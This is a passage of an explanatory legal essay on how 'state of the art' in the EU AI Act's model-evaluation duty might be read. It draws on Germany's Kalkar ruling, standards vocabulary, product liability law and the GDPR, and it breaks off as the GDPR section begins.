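# "State of the Art" as a Legal Standard for Evaluating AI Models

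## What does "state of the art" mean in a law, and why is it used for AI testing?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Some apply only to the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model (the company that develops it and places it on the EU market) to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully, as part of the evaluation. The aim is to find and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly dangers of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights.

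The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches this duty up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Joel Christoph explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Yet the Act does not define "state of the art", although Article 3 defines 68 other terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation". Article 53 also uses the phrase without defining it, requiring providers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to detect when copyright holders have reserved their rights. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in more detail how providers can comply. But Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, or how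 to decide between competing claims.

This looks like an oversight, but European legislators have left the same phrase undefined in many other laws, and they had a reason.

### Four uses of the phrase

In machine learning, a model is state of the art if it has the best score on some benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. People also use the phrase more loosely for the most capable current models. The European Commission has used it this way in its questions and answers on the Act, where it attributes systemic risks to "the most advanced (i.e. state-of-the-art) models". Article 55 instead applies the phrase to the tests. A provider could therefore breach the duty by running outdated tests, even if its model were the best in the world.

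Patent lawyers use "state of the art" to mean prior knowledge. Under the European Patent Convention, it is everything that was public before the inventor filed the application, and an invention is new only if it is not already part of that knowledge. The quality of a method doesn't matter, so a clumsy one from an obscure journal counts as much as the best one in use.

In product liability law, "state of the art" is a defence. The legal scholar Sandra Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, gives the example of the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. Under that directive, a manufacturer whose defective product has harmed someone escapes liability by proving that, when the product went into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

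Safety laws require hospital suppliers, telecoms operators and companies that hold personal data, for example, to take precautions, and they use "state of the art" to set in advance how good those precautions must be. Schmitz finds the phrase in EU legislation on medical devices, radio equipment, machinery, network security and data protection, but no standard legal definition in any of it. Article 55 belongs with these laws. Roughly, the state of the art means the most effective methods available now, whether or not most practitioners have adopted them. German law has developed the idea furthest and treats it as the middle of three levels of care. The lower level is what most practitioners already accept, and the higher is what the latest science would call for, even if nobody can build it yet.

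### Why legislators leave it undefined

Lawyers call a phrase like "state of the art" an undefined legal term. The legislature leaves its meaning open on purpose, and authorities and courts decide what it means case by case. Many laws use "reasonable" in much the same way.

Laws about technology refer to the "state of the art" mainly because fixed rules go out of date. Schmitz writes that legislators want to leave room for improvements over time, and that a provision prescribing a set level of technology would soon be obsolete. The AI Act has this problem with one of its own rules, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it exceeds a fixed threshold of computing power. In April 2026 MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that the threshold reflected the capability of technology from two and a half years earlier. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission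 to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but the old figure applies until it does. A duty to follow the "state of the art" becomes more demanding as better testing methods appear, without any amendment to the Act. Eder and colleagues call this a "dynamic reference".

The drawback is that somebody still has to work out what the phrase requires. According to *Standard Setting*, an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU legislators intended the Act to name the safety outcomes and call for state-of-the-art methods of achieving them, while technical experts would write detailed standards and revise them as methods improve. But writing standards takes time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that for now the burden of definition has shifted to providers, because the Act makes evaluation a legal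 obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning" while experts still disagree about how to evaluate. If a provider and a regulator disagree, a court may have to decide. Schmitz notes that the border between the state of the art and merely accepted practice is fluid, so a court or authority "has to enter into technicians' controversies".

Companies also lose some predictability. A provider can check whether it complies with a fixed rule, even a poor one, but under an open term it has to decide which available methods are best, act on that judgment, and hope the regulator agrees. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much experts agree and how fast the methods change, and AI testing methods change fast.

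### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it may have. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, names three common kinds in its account of the Code of Practice: benchmarks, red teaming (also called adversarial testing) and human uplift studies. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

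*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an uplift study, shows what this can involve. It tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work that could be misused to cause harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group with access to language models or a group with only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that stood in for reverse genetics, a technique for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The uplift is any increase in the AI group's success rate over the other group's that is larger than chance would explain. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers consulted biosecurity and virology experts on the design, and registered their plan before participants started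 so that they could not choose a favorable measure afterwards.

Few evaluations take this much work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question using tasks that people can do at a computer. They compared novices with and without access to language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

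More important for the legal question, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices were evidently not using the models' full abilities, so an evaluator who looked only at the assisted novices would have underestimated what the models could do. Measuring assisted novices makes sense insofar as the worry is about what novices can achieve, but people get better at using these tools, and some of those who would misuse them are not novices.

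### How a weak test can reassure

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full abilities. It includes writing good instructions, giving the model suitable tools, letting it try again after a failure, and giving it enough time. Elicitation matters in tests for dangerous abilities because completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, while failing shows only that it couldn't complete the task under the conditions of that test.

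Time is the easiest of these to measure. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, and evaluators normally limit how many tokens a model can use in each attempt. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how this limit affected success on a collection of narrow cybersecurity tasks. Success rose steadily as the limit increased. For around 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

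Suppose a provider tests a new model on these tasks with a budget of one million tokens. The model fails at that 8%, and the provider reports that the model cannot do them. Every figure in the report is accurate, but a criminal willing to pay for 50 million tokens will find that the model can do those tasks. Eight per cent is not a large share, but these are presumably among the harder tasks, which matter most when judging danger.

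Even after testing a model with a large token budget, an evaluator can always wonder whether someone with more skill or money would get more out of it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests that used larger token budgets, repeated attempts, and a method of condensing the model's earlier work so that it could continue. All of them used one simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. More elaborate scaffolds might change the scores materially, so the paper presents its results as a "conservative lower bound".

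The best argument for putting a standard of quality into the law is that, without one, a provider could comply with Article 55 by running a weak test. It would have some incentive to do so, since weak tests tend to produce favorable results. Writing a particular method into the Act would not have helped much either, because the method could become outdated. A minimum budget of one million tokens might have seemed demanding when the Act was drafted, but AISI found that the latest models reached still higher scores with budgets of more than 100 million.

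### Who has to comply, and since when

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. It counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). In July 2025 CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, but newer and stronger models have since replaced them.

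According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The same duties apply to providers based outside the EU that place their models on the EU market, and to providers that release their models as open source.

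The supervisor is the AI Office, a small part of the European Commission. Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include demanding information, getting access to a model to evaluate it, imposing fines and, in the extreme case, having a model withdrawn from the market. In the intervening year, the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them, and the Commission says it held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. It intends to continue these dialogues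 and to use its new powers where they are not enough.

The timetable was in some doubt because the Commission had proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone other parts of the Act. Christoph noted in May 2026 that the proposal delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. Enforcement began on that date, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A disagreement between a provider and the AI Office about the state of the art can therefore now lead to a fine. However, the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union, not the AI Office, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

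## How did the Kalkar ruling rank technical duties?

The three levels of care in German law come from *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, cited as BVerfGE 49, 89), a Federal Constitutional Court ruling about a nuclear reactor. The court held that the phrase "state of science and technology" was not too vague for a law on nuclear safety. In explaining why, it compared the phrase with two less demanding ones, including "state of the art".

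### The reactor and the farmer

In December 1972, two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued a first partial permit for a power station near the town of Kalkar. The station was to have a fast breeder reactor, which generates electricity while turning a common form of uranium into plutonium that can be used as fuel. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's account, a farmer who lived a kilometre from the site asked the administrative court in Düsseldorf to revoke the permit. The administrative court dismissed his claim in October 1973.

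Under section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could grant a permit only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that the "state of science and technology" required. The Act did not list these precautions, and section 7 did not mention fast breeders.

On appeal, the Higher Administrative Court in Münster doubted that this was constitutional. In August 1977 it suspended the case and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether statutes comply with the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Münster judges thought that breeder reactors could commit the country to producing, transporting and reprocessing plutonium, one form of which has a half-life of more than 24,000 years, and that only parliament could take responsibility for such a choice. An abstract of their decision, OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7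 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), gives the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law as grounds.

The farmer argued that the phrase left officials to weigh the lives and health of the population against the interests of the operator. He also objected that it did not make clear whether the necessary precautions depended on how likely an accident was or on how bad it would be. As evidence, he cited the contradictory decisions that administrative courts had already reached about it. The federal government replied that parliament could not write every safety requirement for a nuclear plant into a statute, and legislated too slowly to keep such a list up to date.

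On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision deeply affects citizens' lives. But parliament had already done so by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors. If unforeseen developments later undermined that decision, the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider it.

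The court then considered whether the phrase was precise enough. It described three ways a legislature can tie a duty to changing technology. All three use undefined legal terms, so administrative authorities, and judges if somebody sues, have to make up for what the court called the "regulatory deficit".

### The three levels

The lowest level is the generally accepted rules of technology. An authority or judge applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think. Marburger's *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) describes these rules as methods that practitioners have tried and found to work. Schmitz traces the idea to building law and adds that technical standards, such as those of the German standards institute DIN, are presumed to reflect the accepted rules unless someone shows otherwise. The duty is fairly predictable, since a company can look up the standard or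 ask what its competitors do. The drawback, as the court noted, is that the accepted rules lag behind the technology. A better method does not count until most practitioners accept it, which may take years.

A legislature can avoid much of this delay by referring to the state of the art. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that a method can belong to the state of the art without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice. An authority must therefore determine which available method is most effective, and it cannot rely on the majority opinion among engineers, because the few who favor a new method may be right.

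Marburger takes his definition of the state of the art from a German statute on air pollution and noise. It covers safety solutions that draw on the latest knowledge and control danger especially well. They need not be common yet, but experiments must have shown that they are suitable for practical use. The standard therefore lags behind new knowledge by roughly the time it takes to develop and test a method, rather than the time it takes for a profession to accept it.

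The price is less certainty. The court acknowledged that authorities and judges find it harder to establish and assess the facts at this level. A company also has a harder time, because it can install the best equipment on the market and fall behind when a competitor brings out something better. (If the better equipment then spreads, it may in time become part of the generally accepted rules.)

The highest level is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act requires. Its most important consequence is that the operator must take every precaution that is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, even if it is not yet technically feasible. If engineers cannot yet build one of these precautions, the authority may not grant the permit. The court took this rule from a 1972 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court about another nuclear plant, Würgassen. The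 widely used English version of the ruling is abridged. It translates "state of science and technology" as "existing scientific knowledge" and leaves out the rule, but Ernst Benda, then the court's president, quoted the German text in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981).

A duty to follow the state of science and technology can be impossible to meet, unlike a duty to follow the state of the art. A company can in principle always use the most effective available method, because the method exists, but it may be unable to do what science considers necessary. The state of science and technology therefore does not lag behind technology and can be ahead of it.

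It also gives companies the least certainty. According to Marburger, an authority has to consider research from other disciplines as well as engineering, and in principle the views of outsiders as well as the prevailing opinion. He excludes hypotheses that scientists have not tested properly, because they are more likely to be wrong, and a law that gave them weight could allow more risk at the highest level than at the lower ones.

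### One detector, three results

Much can depend on the choice of level. Suppose a company wants to open a cold store cooled with ammonia, a toxic gas. The law requires a leak detector, regardless of cost. The company plans to install a sensor that sounds an alarm 60 seconds after a leak begins. Nearly every cold store in the country has used this type for twenty years, and engineers are satisfied with it.

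Two manufacturers now sell an optical sensor that sounds the alarm after five seconds. Independent laboratories have confirmed the figure, but only a handful of cold stores have bought one. Medical researchers have found in several careful studies that a leak of this kind can injure workers within two seconds, but nobody knows how to build a sensor that fast.

If the law requires the generally accepted rules of technology, the company gets its permit, because most practitioners use the 60-second sensor and consider it adequate. The existence of a better sensor makes no difference under this standard.

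If the law requires the state of the art, the authority refuses the permit until the company installs the optical sensor. The company cannot defend the old sensor by showing that everyone else uses it. But the company doesn't have to solve the two-second problem, because no available method solves it.

If the law requires the state of science and technology, the optical sensor is not enough either. Scientists have shown that workers need protection within two seconds, so the company gets no permit until somebody invents a faster sensor or the company finds another way to prevent the injuries, such as keeping workers out of the room.

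The evidence would also differ at each level. A judge could settle a dispute about the accepted rules with a survey of cold stores or a copy of the relevant technical standard. In a dispute about the state of the art, the company might say that the optical sensor gives too many false alarms in damp air, and the judge would have to decide whether the laboratory tests had ruled that out. At the highest level, the parties would argue about the medical studies and might hardly discuss sensors.

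### Residual risk

The court did not interpret the duty to follow the latest science as requiring absolute certainty. Taken literally, that duty could stop every nuclear plant, since no scientist can prove that an accident will never happen. Benda recounts that, according to the court, a duty to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and prevent the state from approving most uses of technology. In a passage that Marburger quotes, the judges described scientific knowledge as only ever "the latest state of unrefuted possible error".

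The court instead adopted a "standard of practical reason", borrowed from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. An authority may grant a permit only if, according to the state of science and technology, damage is "practically excluded". The worse the possible damage, the lower its probability must be. The remaining uncertainty is residual risk, which everyone must accept as part of living in society. Benda concluded that citizens have no fundamental right to a life without risk but can demand that the state keep risk to a minimum.

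This fits with the rule about precautions that nobody can build yet. The authority must first determine which precautions are needed to make damage practically impossible. If any of them is missing, for whatever reason, it must refuse the permit. If all of them are in place, an objector cannot block the plant merely by pointing out that an accident is still conceivable. In the cold store, the injuries within two seconds are a danger that researchers have demonstrated, while a leak caused by a falling meteorite would be a residual risk.

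Most real cases lie in between, and the court gave no numerical threshold for deciding them. Marburger asks whether danger begins when the chance of an accident is one in 100,000 per plant per year, one in a million or one in ten million. He thinks science cannot answer this, because the answer depends on how much risk people ought to accept.

The court also did not say clearly whether cost matters, and Benda found no direct statement about it in the ruling. Marburger thought that the wording, read literally, excluded cost altogether, but that the court could not have meant this. Engineers can make almost anything safer by adding another safeguard, so if cost were ignored, the duty would never end. He considered cost irrelevant when a danger is clear. Between clear danger and acceptable risk, however, he thought an operator may stop when an accident is sufficiently unlikely and further safeguards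 would cost far more than they were worth. Benda considered such weighing constitutional, as long as cost did not decide whether science required a precaution.

Marburger's reading seems more workable, since some limit is needed and "practical reason" does not supply one. But that reading makes the highest level less absolute than the sentence about refusing permits suggests. An operator could not avoid a necessary precaution by showing that it was impossible, but if the risk was small enough, the operator could argue that the precaution was too expensive to be necessary.

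### Why the court accepted open terms

The farmer's complaint that the phrase was too vague remains unanswered. The Basic Law requires statutes to be reasonably precise, and the court said that the necessary precision depends on the subject and on how intensely the rules affect people. This test might seem to favor the farmer, since few subjects affect people more than the safety of a nearby nuclear reactor.

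The court drew the opposite conclusion, that the open wording served the "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". These are the rights to life and physical integrity. The court had already held that the state must protect them against other people as well as respect them itself. In a nuclear case, this means the state must protect a plant's neighbors from its operator.

Fixed safety rules go out of date, and people living near the reactor would have borne the risk. If parliament had written the best safety measures of 1959 into that year's Atomic Energy Act, an operator in 1972 could have complied with the Act while ignoring thirteen years of research.

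The court said that rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back both technical progress and the protection of rights, and would be a step backwards for safety. The judges therefore considered it a misunderstanding of the requirement of precision to force parliament to adopt such rules. They accepted that some legal uncertainty would result, but thought it better than unworkable rules or no rules. They also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the safety measures.

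This argument is persuasive about the effects of a fixed rule, but it assumes that authorities will use the freedom an open term gives them. If officials lack the expertise to follow the research, or keep applying old requirements, the neighbors get no more protection than they would from an outdated statute, and the operator gets less certainty.

Marburger took such doubts seriously. He reported critics' complaints that the open terms were empty and left the limits of acceptable risk to authorities and courts that were not equipped to set them. The jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann had warned of a "flight into general clauses" nearly fifty years earlier, and Marburger thought that in technical safety law this could look like a flight from political responsibility.

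He also gave the example of an engineer who has to check whether a concrete ceiling will hold. Being told that the ceiling must comply with the accepted rules is of little help, because the engineer needs to know how thick it should be, how to mix the concrete and where to put the steel. Statutes rarely contain such details, so people look for them in technical standards, most of which do not bind the courts.

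Benda defended the ruling but saw much the same difficulty. He observed that the expert committees who write technical rules largely determine the state of the art in practice, and can sometimes freeze it. He wanted the committees to have balanced expertise and to consider minority opinions, and he thought parliament should set rules for their membership and procedures before courts deferred to them. In its 1985 ruling on a planned plant at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court cited Kalkar when it held that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a legal pleading published by the doctors' group IPPNW.

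### What the ruling did not decide

The Atomic Energy Act used the highest level, so the court's descriptions of the generally accepted rules and the state of the art are explanation and not part of the holding. Nobody in the case argued about whether a device was state of the art, and the court gave no procedure for choosing between competing methods. The more detailed definitions, such as Marburger's requirement that experiments have shown a method to be suitable, come from other statutes and legal scholars.

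The court also did not find that the Kalkar reactor was safe. It upheld the law governing that decision and left the authorities and the administrative courts to judge the reactor itself. Builders eventually completed the plant at a cost of about 7 billion marks, but it never went into operation, and the project ended in 1991.

The court's explanation is still used, although the reactor project has ended. Before the ruling, German law had no agreed way to compare its many technical clauses. Writers have counted about forty kinds, according to DVGW, the technical association of the German gas and water industry, which also notes that the three-level scale began with Kalkar. A legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, sorts technical clauses into the same three basic types, according to how widespread the required technique is.

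The scale can arguably be applied outside nuclear law. Benda thought that nuclear safety differed from other technical safety in the size of the possible damage, but not in principle. Schmitz points out that the court defined the levels without reference to any particular technology, and argues that they can therefore work in all technical fields and in EU law. But this argument rests on the scale's usefulness, and a German court's description of German statutes does not bind those who interpret EU legislation.

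## Does EU law use the same three levels?

No EU statute sets out the three-level scale, and a German court cannot add it to one. Unless a provision of EU law refers to national law, its terms have an autonomous meaning, which is the same in every member state. The European Court of Justice determines that meaning from the provision's wording, context and purpose. If national courts could each follow their own traditions, the same safety measure might be lawful in Germany and unlawful in France.

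In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice considered whether a British statute had properly implemented an EU directive. The judges considered what the directive meant before comparing the British wording with it.

The German version of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, the term that the Kalkar judges placed in the middle of their scale. However, all official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the German version has no special weight. The term does not always have the Kalkar meaning even in German, since the German text of the European Patent Convention uses it for prior knowledge.

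### The argument for carrying the scale over

To support her view that the scale works in EU law, Schmitz cites a life cycle described by TeleTrusT, a German IT security association. A new security measure starts out as scientific knowledge. It becomes state of the art when it comes onto the market, and a generally accepted rule as more companies adopt it. If practitioners later stop recognizing it, nobody should use it any more. Technologies can go through these stages in any country, whatever the local statutes call the stages.

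Schmitz also finds some support in EU legislation. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists the cost of implementation separately from the state of the art. She infers that the state of the art is objective, meaning that it depends on what is available on the market, not on what a particular company can afford. This resembles the middle level, as do the "best available techniques" that EU law requires to limit industrial pollution.

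None of this shows that EU legislators had the three levels in mind, and a court interpreting their words would care more about that. If they did, they would probably have used a different phrase for each level, and done so consistently. The AI Act is a good place to check because "state of the art" appears in several of its articles.

### One phrase, several meanings

Article 8 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. These systems are a separate category from the models in Article 55. How providers meet the requirements depends on each system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 8* shows.

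Anyone who knows the Kalkar ruling will find the wording odd, because it combines the lowest level's test, general recognition, with the middle level's name.

The same combination appears in the Council of the European Union's German and French texts of the Act, as adopted in 2024, so it is not a quirk of the English version.

| AI Act | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1), high-risk systems | generally acknowledged state of the art | allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik | état de la technique généralement reconnu |
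| Article 55(1)(a), model evaluation | state of the art | Stand der Technik | état de la technique |
| Article 53(1)(c), copyright | state-of-the-art technologies | modernste Technologien | technologies de pointe |
| Article 51(3), computing threshold | state of the art | Stand der Technik | état de la technique |

In all three languages, the words "generally acknowledged" appear in Article 8 but not in Article 55, so the difference is probably not a translation error. Lawyers usually assume that different words in the same statute mean different things. On that assumption, Article 55 is stricter, and a provider must use the most effective evaluation methods available even if most experts have not yet accepted them. It would make sense for the Act to require more of the companies with the most capable models.

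But the contrast is fairly weak evidence. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and they may never have compared its wording with Article 8. Article 55 also calls for "standardised" protocols and tools, and a method is hard to standardise without some agreement about it.

The other two articles in the table suggest that the drafters used the phrase loosely. For the copyright duty in Article 53, the German version has "most modern technologies" and the French "cutting-edge technologies", neither of which is the usual legal term. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the "state of the art", and here the German version does use *Stand der Technik*, the German name for the middle level. But a threshold for classifying models is not a safety method, so the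 phrase must refer to how far AI technology has advanced, which is not a level on the scale.

### What "generally acknowledged" adds

One could read Article 8 as the lowest level under another name, so that a method counts only once most practitioners accept it as normal practice. One could also read it as the middle level with a stricter standard of proof, so that a method counts once experts generally acknowledge it as the most effective, even if few companies use it yet.

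In the cold store example, suppose nearly all engineers have read the laboratory results and agree that the optical sensor is better, but most cold stores still have the 60-second sensor. The company can install the 60-second sensor if "generally acknowledged" refers to normal practice, but it needs the optical sensor if the phrase refers to expert opinion about which sensor works best.

CDBF's *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, comes closer to the first reading. It takes the phrase to mean well-established and recognized best practices, and excludes research that is experimental or not mature enough. The European Commission's summary of Article 8 instead tells providers to consider "the latest developments in AI technology". The two are hard to reconcile, because the latest developments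 are often too new to have been acknowledged. The Commission's summary is not legally binding, and CDBF's reading fits the article's wording better.

Article 50 of the Act also supports that reading. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial. When choosing a technique, they must consider the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under the article, technical standards may reflect that state of the art. German courts similarly use technical standards as evidence of the generally accepted rules.

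The phrase "state of the art" is older than the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 uses it in requiring that a device's risks be acceptable given the benefits to patients. A note in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, explains that the state of the art is what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and need not be the most advanced solution. A manufacturer of heart monitors who reads "generally acknowledged state of the art" in the AI Act will probably assume it means the same there.

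### How standards bodies define the terms

People who write technical standards have their own vocabulary, EN 45020, which defines the state of the art as the stage that technical capability has reached at a given time, based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. DIN's *Standardization and related activities* (2007) lists EN 45020 as the European edition of an international guide, ISO/IEC Guide 2.

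The definition covers only "consolidated" findings, which excludes a finding from one laboratory last month, however good it is. It also has no test for which method is most effective, the main question at the middle level of the German scale.

The vocabulary has a second term, *acknowledged rule of technology*, which looks like the lowest German level. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in its 2013 entry as a technical provision that a majority of representative experts regard "as reflecting the state of the art". A standard on a technical subject is presumed to be such a rule when it is approved, if the interested parties cooperated on it through consultation and consensus.

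The Kalkar ruling treats the accepted rules and the state of the art as different levels, but the standards vocabulary hardly separates them. The vocabulary defines the state of the art as a body of consolidated knowledge, and an acknowledged rule as a provision that most experts consider to reflect that knowledge. It has no term for a superior method that most experts have not yet accepted, although the middle level in German law exists to cover such methods.

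This matters outside standards committees because the Commission has adopted much of their vocabulary. CDBF reports that a draft of the Commission's request for AI standards defines the state of the art in nearly the same terms, as a level of capability based on consolidated knowledge, and adds that it is recognized as good practice. Committees that follow this definition will tend to write standards that reflect what experts already agree on.

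KAN, a German commission that deals with workplace safety in standards, argues in *Standardization and the state of the art* that a standard must reflect the state of the art at least on the day of publication, and that committees may not settle a disagreement by falling back on the lowest common denominator. Yet KAN reports that the rules for standards bodies call for a revision only when a new technology is sufficiently stable and has become established on the market. A standard revised under those rules will usually be some way behind the best available method.

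EU product law does not always take this cautious view. According to KAN, the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive defines a solution as state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. Whether a cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that type of machine and how serious the possible harm is. Manufacturers do not have to use solutions that are still in development.

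That is recognizably the middle level, since it requires the most effective method, not the usual one. But the guide makes cost part of the definition, while the GDPR lists it separately. A safety device that is far too expensive is therefore not state of the art for that type of machine under the guide. On Schmitz's reading of the GDPR, an expensive security measure can be state of the art, but its cost may still excuse a company from using it. The two approaches often lead to the same result, but they can differ when a statute mentions the state of the art but not cost, as in Article 55.

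### The highest level in product liability

The 1985 product liability directive contains the clearest EU counterpart to the state of science and technology, a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Its German version uses the Kalkar term, *Stand der Wissenschaft und Technik*.

The Court of Justice explained the defence in the 1997 case against the United Kingdom. Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by showing it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

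The European Court of Justice agreed that the test was the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level", rather than industry practice. It did not matter whether the producer had that knowledge. The Commission still lost the case because it had not shown that British courts would interpret their statute in a way that conflicted with the directive.

The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. They admitted that this requirement would be difficult to apply and left that problem to national courts. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had given an example, according to a Mondaq report on a later English case about blood infected with hepatitis C. He compared a study by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal with similar work published only in a Chinese-language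 journal in Manchuria. A European producer should know about the American study, but probably not the other one.

The directive's defence closely resembles the standard in Kalkar, since under both the latest science counts even if the whole industry ignores it. The wording of the defence also does not excuse a producer who could have discovered a defect but had no practical way to remove it. However, the German Atomic Energy Act sets requirements that an operator must meet before it gets a permit, while the directive governs liability after somebody has been hurt. The directive does not oblige a company to follow the latest research, but a company that ignores that research may have to pay damages.

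Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence, adds the court's word "objective", and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An AI company could therefore face two standards for the same product. Suppose it tests a model with the best tools available, but a published paper describes a dangerous flaw that those tools cannot detect. The company may have met the state of the art under Article 55 and still be unable to use the defence if the flaw injures someone.

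### Reading the phrase through reasonableness

A recent proposal in legal scholarship starts from general ideas about risk instead of the German scale. It interprets the AI Act's "state of the art" together with reasonableness and the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The state of the art determines which safeguards the company must consider, so a previously acceptable risk may become unacceptable as better safeguards appear.

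The comparison works fairly well for high-risk systems, because Article 9 of the Act contains similar ideas. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. So if the best available safeguards still leave an unacceptable risk, the provider cannot excuse itself by saying that nothing better exists.

The proposal helps less with model evaluation. Article 55(1)(a) does not mention acceptable risk, feasibility or cost. An evaluation measures how dangerous a model is but does not itself make the model safer, and the provider needs that information before it can judge whether another safeguard is worth the money. Defining the state of the art by what a reasonable competitor would do can also lower the standard, because if all competitors run weak tests, a weak test looks reasonable.

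### Where each phrase fits best

A question mark means that the wording could also support another level.

| Text | Phrase | Place on the three-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability directives | state of scientific and technical knowledge | Highest, but as a defence and only for accessible knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 55 | state of the art | Middle (?) |
| AI Act, Article 53 | state-of-the-art technologies | Middle (?) |
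| GDPR | state of the art | Middle, with cost as a separate factor |
| Machinery Directive, as the Commission's guide explains it | state of the art | Middle, with cost as part of the definition |
| AI Act, Article 8, and Medical Devices Regulation | generally acknowledged state of the art | Between lowest and middle (?) |
| AI Act, Article 50 | generally acknowledged state of the art, with reference to technical standards | Lowest (?) |
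| EN 45020 | state of the art | Between lowest and middle (?) |
| EN 45020 | acknowledged rule of technology | Lowest |

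## What has the GDPR shown about applying the standard?

The phrase "state of the art" appears in Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR. The regulation has applied since 25 May 2018, so courts, regulators and companies have had more than eight years to work out what the phrase means for data security.

### One factor among several

Article 32 requires controllers (the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data) and processors (those that handle the data on their behalf) to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In choosing their security measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people.

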